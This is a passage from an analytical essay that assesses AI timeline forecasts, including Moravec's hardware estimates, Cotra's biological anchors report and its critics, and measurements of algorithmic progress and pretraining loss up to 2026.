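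The requirement can also be partly tested. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each word it writes, so one that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 50 words per second needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s. An agent that runs a hundred copies at once needs 10¹⁵. Both figures are below the top of the lowest category, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 10 percent chance. Models of roughly this kind can now do many hours of skilled programming without help. They don't meet the contest's definition, and the work they cannot yet do may need much more computation. But a range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s now looks too high, at least for office work.

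### Right date, wrong reason?

If human-level AI arrives around 2028 or 2029, Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's will be among the most accurate long-range technology predictions ever made. It would still be wrong to credit the hardware reasoning behind them without checking which hardware produced the AI.

Moravec reasoned that AI must wait until a brain's worth of computing costs about as much as a household appliance. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human, when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Developers now use far more expensive hardware to train a single model. Training Grok 4 took about 350 million chip-hours on the assumptions used earlier. If the run lasted 100 days, it used about 146,000 H100s. At $26,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $3.8 billion. Together they could perform about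 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, 1.5 million times what Moravec thought a brain needed.

He therefore underestimated the hardware required by a factor of over a million, and what people would pay for it by a factor of nearly four million. The two errors almost cancel because the date formula uses only the ratio of the requirement to the budget. He forecast the price of a unit of computing well, but the rest of his accuracy looks like luck. Nothing in his account of the retina or of household robots implied that a company would spend billions to train one model and then sell its services to millions of people at once.

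His requirement was so low mainly because it included the compute needed to run a system but not to train it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast added training compute for this reason.

The best defence of Moravec and Kurzweil is that they were right about the broader trend, that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades and AI would improve as it did. Legg based a forecast on that trend alone. He has said that he read Kurzweil's 1999 book around 2001 and accepted that computing power and data would both grow exponentially. He inferred that algorithms able to use more of both would become increasingly valuable. This describes how today's systems came about better than any of the brain estimates do. It would hold whether the brain performs 10¹³ or 10²¹ operations per second, but it does not imply any particular year.

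## What did the 2020 biological anchors report get right and wrong?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI). She pictured TAI as AI that raises the growth of the world economy from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Her forecast covers one approach, training a very large neural network, and she did not compare its cost with that of other approaches.

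### How much training?

For her main scenarios, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = running compute × horizon length × number of training examples

Cotra estimated that running the model would take 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than natural ones. Such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. From experiments on existing networks, she estimated that a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many training examples.

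The horizon length is how long a model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one learning how to master new trades might need months of experience per example. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

She worked through the small case of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. Feedback takes about an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model could be smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and running at 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Her rule requires about 65 billion examples, so training takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which could explain why nobody had done it.

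Cotra thought a transformative model might need such long horizons because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and evolution had selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years. But she also described two ways around the problem, both of which developers now use. People could reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, or researchers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together.

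She was unsure which biological quantity was the right guide, so she built a probability distribution for each and weighted them. The last column compares her medians with the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 |
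| Short horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 20,000 |
| Genome | The size of the genome, as the number of parameters | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 6 million |
| Medium horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback in minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60 million |
| Long horizon | The brain's speed, with feedback in weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 200 billion |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion |
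| None of these | – | Above the evolution anchor | 10% | – |

Other accounts give different numbers of anchors, partly because the brain's speed appears here three times. Scott Alexander counts five in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He also puts the evolution figure at 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

The lifetime anchor needed the most adjustment. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra multiplied the brain figure by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person would read in a hundred lifetimes.

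Cotra then cut off the low end of every distribution, reasoning that companies would already have trained transformative AI if so little computing were enough. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. The argument assumes that markets had priced AI sensibly, and Cotra noted that the lifetime anchor implied they had not. Nvidia's shares have since risen more than tenfold. This suggests that market prices in 2020 were weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, though it doesn't show that the anchor is right.

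### From FLOP to a year

These figures are for 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The total reduction was limited to 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor, and up to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

She then forecast how much computing the biggest spender could buy. The spreadsheet she published with the report starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. In it, computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

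For the medium-horizon anchor, the computation a developer could afford reaches the requirement in about 2045. By then, 1 percent of American output would be about $440 billion and a dollar would buy 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer could afford about 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, the lowest Cotra allowed. Repeating this calculation for the whole weighted distribution gives the headline result, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarised as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

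These are the chances that somebody can afford the training run. Cotra explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that she used affordability as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. It could arrive earlier if researchers find a cheaper route, or later if they have the computing power but lack the data or training environments to use it.

In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists several corrections she made to her hardware prices at that time. Newer chips were two or three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid a half to a third of the public rental price, and developers were getting half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raised her estimate for 2025 nearly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

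### The largest training runs beside the anchors

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025, which at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 that year after a run of about the same size and cost. When Cotra wrote the report, the largest runs had used 10²³ FLOP or a few times that, so she correctly predicted growth of more than a thousandfold in five years.

Other forecasters did much worse on spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. According to Hadshar, their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. They also expected spending to take 8.4 years to double and chip prices to fall more slowly than Cotra did. Using their inputs would have moved her model's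 median to about 2090. In 2022 Cotra herself became somewhat less confident about the $1 billion run, which happened three years later.

Cotra's price forecasts are harder to score because the result depends on the price and speed assumed. An H100 rented at October 2026 rates and run at 40 percent of peak speed supplies about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to her original figure for 2025. Counting only the purchase price and assuming full speed gives 6 × 10¹⁸, more than her revised figure.

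Grok 4's training run used only a twentieth of the lifetime anchor's median compute, but its developers had better algorithms than those of 2020. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, a rate that Epoch AI's data support, training Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is about ten times the lifetime median and about an eightieth of the short-horizon median. Developers rarely publish compute figures for newer models, but if training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest of late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, half the short-horizon median.

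The models of 2026 do roughly what Cotra expected of short-horizon training. In 2020 she thought it could automate more than 5 percent of paid work, including customer service, routine programming and research assistance. She was less sure it could transform the economy, and growth is still far below 30 percent a year. On this evidence, the lifetime anchor's median looks too low, although its distribution had a long tail of higher values. The short- and medium-horizon anchors remain plausible.

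Alexander thinks the evidence already rules out the short-horizon anchor. He cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long a person would need to do them. By early 2026 models could complete tasks of several hours, and AI had not yet transformed the economy. But these task lengths don't show how long the models' training horizons had to be, because Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback in training. As she pointed out, a model that receives feedback every few seconds may still learn to do work that takes hours.

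### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody infers that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so a better estimate of the brain's computation would not fix the method. In his view, comparing their FLOP seems more reasonable than comparing their watts only because we know less about how either turns computation into intelligence.

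Chips can carry out steps in sequence much faster than brains can. Few neurons can fire more than 200 times per second, so the brain can complete only about a hundred sequential steps in the time it takes to recognise something, and it relies on doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion sequential steps per second, and some problems take far fewer operations when they are solved in sequence. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. He doesn't conclude that the first human-level AI will do so, because builders who know little about intelligence might need far more.

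Including the computation used in training does not answer this objection. An evolution anchor replaces the computation done by one brain with the computation done by animals over hundreds of millions of years, but researchers who invent and test programs use computation in ways that have little to do with either.

Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that researchers would wait thirty years for the methods of 2020 to become affordable. If those methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he expected people to find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten quotes one of his challenges: play Go at professional level with the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion a decade later. This ought to work if better algorithms only halved the computing power needed about every three years. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn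 how to train networks with many layers, and 16 times the computing power would not have supplied the missing ideas.

The Go example is a good argument against assuming that a decade of new ideas would only modestly reduce the computing needed. The objection to biology is less damaging to Cotra's main anchors. She took the size of the network from the brain but estimated the number of training examples from experiments with real networks. If the brain is a poor guide to size, the forecast is wrong by however much larger or smaller the network has to be. That error could be large, but researchers can learn about it by training bigger networks, without more neuroscience.

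Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but replied in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report was still useful as a soft upper bound on when AI would arrive. If brute-force training would eventually work, a better idea can only bring the date forward. Karnofsky could therefore accept Yudkowsky's argument about new methods as a reason to expect AI before the 2050s.

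The bound is soft partly because it assumes computing will keep getting cheaper for decades. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. The evolution anchor might also be too low to serve as a ceiling. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that simulating the environment in which creatures evolve might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems, which are all that Cotra's figure covers.

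An upper bound can also mislead people who treat it as a best guess. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, written in December 2025, Yudkowsky argues that funders' beliefs about timing centred on Cotra's median and that this distorted what they paid for. His criticism of the emphasis on the median is reasonable. But Cotra's report also gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, and funders who took that seriously had a good reason to prepare for it to arrive within about ten years.

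### Why the date came out so late

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with better algorithms, had grown about three times as fast each year as Cotra and Davidson had assumed.

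| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, which is right for quantities that multiply, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap.

In a rough calculation, faster growth in effective compute brings the forecast forward by about ten years. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Effective compute would reach that level in about 2041 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives about 2033. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

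Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a goal that nobody has reached. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, the rough calculation would give about 2038. Her adjustment caused part of the error, and the rest came from using image classifiers as a guide to the most advanced models, where algorithms have improved faster.

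Her limit on algorithmic progress also affects the date. She allowed only a thousandfold improvement in total for the medium anchor, whereas threefold improvement every year for 11 years gives nearly 180,000-fold. Under her limit, algorithmic progress would have run out in about 2026, and the rough calculation would give about 2035 instead of 2031. A forecaster who corrects the rate therefore also has to decide how long it can last.

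Alexander concludes that Cotra got nearly everything right except the rate of algorithmic progress, and that this one error was enough to ruin the forecast. He had earlier reported the defence, made against Yudkowsky, that the model already had a term for algorithmic progress and wasn't very sensitive to it. That defence now looks weak, because the model may have been insensitive to the modest changes people tried, but it was sensitive to raising the rate from 1.3 to 3.0.

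He also notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches what many people in the field now expect. This only weakly supports the model, because those people have seen the same growth in computing and may be extrapolating from it too. The date has not yet arrived, and if transformative AI comes in 2045 after all, the correction will have made the forecast worse.

One rebuttal to Alexander is that the method itself failed and that correcting a parameter afterwards proves nothing. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, recalls that at the time he changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. A sceptic can reply that a model which gives 2030 or 2050 depending on which inputs the user prefers adds little to the user's intuition. Kokotajlo says that working with the model changed his intuitions, though he accepts that they still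 played a central part.

The rebuttal also credits Yudkowsky with predicting a change of method. Since 2024, developers have made models much more capable by having them reason at length before answering. This uses extra compute each time a model runs, but Cotra's forecasting model includes only training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, two or three times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecast based only on training compute would therefore have underestimated GPT-5.

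How much this counts against Cotra depends on whether long reasoning is a new method. It resembles the chains of short steps that she suggested in 2020, and the models that do it are still large trained networks. A model that reasons for long enough will also eventually cost more than a person. Alexander thinks the effect was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come sooner than the report's median suggested. But most of the acceleration so far has come from more computing and steadily better algorithms, both of which Cotra's model tracks.

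### What averaging over anchors can correct

Each anchor's weight reflects how likely Cotra thought that anchor was to be right. Combining the anchors therefore doesn't reduce error the way averaging several measurements of the same thing does when their errors are independent. If training needs 10³¹ FLOP, the long-horizon anchor is wrong, and including it does not make the short-horizon estimate more accurate.

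David Roodman, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, wanted to combine the anchors by requiring them to agree, which amounts to multiplying their probability distributions. Commenters on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* objected that this treats rival hypotheses as separate evidence about one fact, and Cotra does seem to have intended the anchors as rival hypotheses. Multiplying would give a much narrower range of answers, and nothing in the biology justifies that extra confidence.

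Alexander defends the average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the medium-horizon anchor. But Cotra's weights guarantee roughly this result. She put 35 percent on the hypotheses below the medium-horizon anchor and 35 percent on those above it, so the middle of the distribution had to fall near that anchor. The cancellation results from her judgement about the weights, so it can't independently support that judgement.

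A weighted mixture limits the effect of one wrong anchor, but it cannot correct an error that all the anchors share. All of them use an estimate of the brain's or nervous system's computing speed. For the three horizon anchors, a tenfold error in that estimate changes the training requirement almost a hundredfold, because a larger network also needs more examples. The mixture also cannot help if the true requirement depends on something that none of the anchors describes. Cotra's 10 percent for "none of these" covers only the possibility that training needs more computation than the evolution anchor estimates.

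Cotra used a distribution for the training requirement but single forecasts for the price of computing, spending and the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that this made the model overconfident. At 10.7-fold growth a year, choosing the medium-horizon anchor over the short one delays the forecast date by three and a half years. Using 3.6-fold growth instead of 10.7-fold delays the medium anchor's date by nearly ten years. The report focused mostly on the anchors, but the growth rates affected the date more.

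### Forecasts without biology

Some later forecasters have kept Cotra's comparison between the computing that AI needs and the computing that people can afford, but they no longer use biology to estimate how much AI needs. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model bases that estimate on the performance of existing AI, fitting it to how much AI already speeds up research and how much revenue it earns. Forecasters can therefore correct the estimate every few months with new data of a kind that the brain and the genome can't supply.

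Researchers have observed only modest speed-ups and have to extrapolate to much larger ones. Suppose AI made research 25 percent faster at one level of effective compute and 50 percent faster after a tenfold increase, and a forecaster wants to know when research will go five times as fast, a gain of 400 percent. Two curves that both fit these observations give very different answers. If the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, three more increases are enough, which would take about three years at 10.7-fold annual growth. If each increase instead adds another 25 percentage points, it would take 14 more increases and nearly 14 years.

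## Why does the computing power needed for a given ability keep falling?

Cotra's forecast gave a late date mainly because she assumed algorithms would improve slowly. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking the least training compute that any method needs to reach it. If the requirement falls from 10²⁰ FLOP to 10¹⁹, algorithms have become ten times as efficient at that level. Researchers keep the level fixed because new models usually perform better and also use more compute, which makes it hard to tell whether the method itself has improved.

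Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code until each matched that score, and calculated what the training had cost:

training FLOP = FLOP per image × images in the training set × passes through the set

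By 2019, a network called EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute, which gives the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from. Over the same years, Moore's law at its original pace would have made computing only 11 times more efficient. EfficientNet needed 1/22 as many passes through the images and half as much computation per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, used 2.6 times as much computation per pass as AlexNet but needed only 1/11 as many passes.

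Several ideas contributed to the gain. Hernandez and Brown credit networks with fewer connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, rescaling of the signals between layers, and automated searches for better designs. Choosing the right network size also helped. When they shrank an oversized network to suit AlexNet's level of accuracy, it became 2.1 times as efficient.

The 44-fold gain is a rough figure. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A small change in how quickly the later networks adjusted their parameters often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

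### Estimates for language models

Language models seem to have improved faster. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms improved about 22,000-fold. They cautioned that they had not directly observed a gain that large in their data. They also found that growth in compute had probably done more than better algorithms to improve performance since 2014.

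*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. The agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the threefold estimate uses prices as a proxy for efficiency.

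The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated a far faster fall using newer models, from 2023 to 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a line through the models that had reached a given score with the least training compute, and found that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out. It also measures the compute needed to match a result that somebody has already achieved, which a developer can greatly reduce by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

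*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, reports that published estimates range from 3- to 60-fold a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the disagreement may come from treating efficiency as one number for both small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most had cut the computing power needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

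They then trained both types at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of the notable models of 2017. One plausible reason is that an LSTM compresses all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, while a transformer can use the earlier words directly. That difference should matter more once a model is good enough to use distant context.

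Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of computation for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers had cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of text had cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted by a further factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the new architecture and the better balance account for 88 percent of it. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be just 20-fold, less than the gain from a decade of Moore's law.

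If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress happened because developers could afford larger training runs. Effective compute is usually calculated by multiplying the growth in compute by the gain in efficiency. Hernandez and Brown, for example, multiplied 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase. Forecasters who extend both trends assume that efficiency would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues' account implies that a limit on spending or electricity would slow both compute growth and efficiency gains.

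The measured rate also depends on which older method is the baseline. In a "mixture of experts" transformer, only part of the network processes each word. Across a series of ever larger transformers of this kind, efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A graph could therefore show exponential progress in years when nobody improved on the current method.

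The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation and are sensitive to small errors in the LSTM's trend. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, perhaps because the experiments did not cover improvements in training data. I have more confidence in the finding that the gap widens than in the figure of 352. A widening gap makes it harder to choose between two methods, because in a small test the method that works better at large scale can look only slightly better, or even worse.

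### Easy and hard tasks

For image recognition, the rate at which the compute requirement fell barely depended on the level of performance, though Hernandez and Brown had expected it to depend heavily. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a much more accurate classifier than AlexNet, halved every 17 months. The rate varied far more between tasks. For machine translation, the requirement fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. It fell eightfold in a year for Go and fivefold in two months for the video game Dota, though in both cases a single research group was improving its own program.

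Scale explains part of this. A hard task needs more training compute, and methods whose advantage grows with compute save the most there.

Measurement also starts late, because nobody can track how much compute an ability needs until some system has it. The record therefore leaves out the improvements that first made the ability feasible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. The fastest progress on a hard task may therefore come before anyone can measure it. Cotra had assumed the opposite for transformative AI, that progress towards an unreached goal would be slower than progress on a benchmark. There is little direct evidence for either view.

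Once a system has reached a given level of ability, other developers can often match it with less computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress matters most below the frontier, where it lets developers build small models with abilities that once required large ones. At the frontier, better performance has come mainly from training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in the paper's data. Someone who measures only how fast developers catch up will therefore overestimate how fast the computing power needed for new abilities falls.

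### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested how much of the gain comes from training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one open recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models on different pairings of recipe and dataset, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed could do the largest of these runs in about seven hours.

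The models had learned from different texts, so their loss on one fixed text could not be compared fairly. The researchers instead used scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, over six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

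The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers filtered the text with classifiers trained to predict what would improve a model.

This result conflicts less with the work of Gundlach and colleagues than the title suggests. The largest gain Gundlach's group found came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. That had already happened by 2019, so it falls outside the period that Patel and Han studied. Both groups found that later changes to the transformer saved relatively little compute at small scale.

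The figure of 3.7 probably understates what better models have contributed at large scale. Training a very large model can fail because its numbers grow out of control or the chips run out of memory, and much research on models has gone into preventing such failures. That work makes large runs possible but doesn't necessarily reduce the compute a small run needs.

The 12.0 may overstate the value of better data for large models. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, than to a large one, which can absorb a lot of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times in training gives worse results than using a larger, less selective dataset. Grok 4's training run was 50 million times as large as the biggest run in this experiment, so the ratio of data gains to model gains may not hold at that scale.

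If data has nevertheless been the main source of progress, future progress is uncertain. People are not producing another internet's worth of text, and filtering can improve a fixed body of text only so far. Developers also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

### The loss records of 2026

Outside researchers have had to rely on small experiments partly because the leading developers publish so little about their own models. OpenAI made an exception in November 2026, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). It gives the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training.

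Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to calculate a model's loss. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. If the loss falls by 0.1, the typical probability given to the right token has risen by about 10.5 percent.

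Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, and her co-authors Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the right token rose about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast as the earlier one.

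OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka wished it had also shown training FLOP. Without that, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, so the chart does not measure algorithmic progress in the sense used so far.

The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the chart does not correct for the change, it understates the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

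If the acceleration is real, delayed work arriving all at once may explain it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's view, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could do several larger training runs in quick succession on computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certain.

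Broad indices of AI capability show no break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output. Better use of it can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may therefore have improved mostly through longer reasoning in some years and mostly through better pretraining in others.

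The two explanations are compatible, since a company that concentrates on reasoning for two years could easily fall behind on pretraining. Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives some support for a delay. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

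A forecaster who believes the new rate will last would expect OpenAI's loss to fall by another 0.16 in the coming year. One who thinks the 2026 drop came from several years of work might instead use the average for the whole record, roughly 0.05 a year.

### Reasoning for longer instead of training more

Developers can also make a model more capable without improving its pretraining loss. After pretraining, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as a solved problem or a working program. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. According to Techkoll's report on Kaplan's article, large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

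Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If those scores use Epoch AI's scale, the 22-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150).

Loss doesn't capture this kind of gain because researchers calculate it by giving the model the correct text so far at every step and having it predict only the next token. Solving a hard problem may require thousands of tokens of the model's own reasoning, in which it has to correct mistakes and try other approaches. A model can get much better at that without getting better at predicting the next token in code someone else wrote.

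Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so supply rewards for training. The fourth measure, on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is another reason for the rate to differ between tasks, and it depends more on how easily a computer can check an answer than on how hard the task is for people.

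Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning takes much more compute to run. Suppose that long reasoning lets a developer train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶, which saves 4.5 × 10²⁶. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If it writes 50,000 more tokens per answer, each answer takes an extra 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 45 billion answers use up the saving. For a few thousand difficult research problems, long reasoning takes far less compute than the larger training run, but a service that answered a billion questions a day this way would use up the saving in 45 days.

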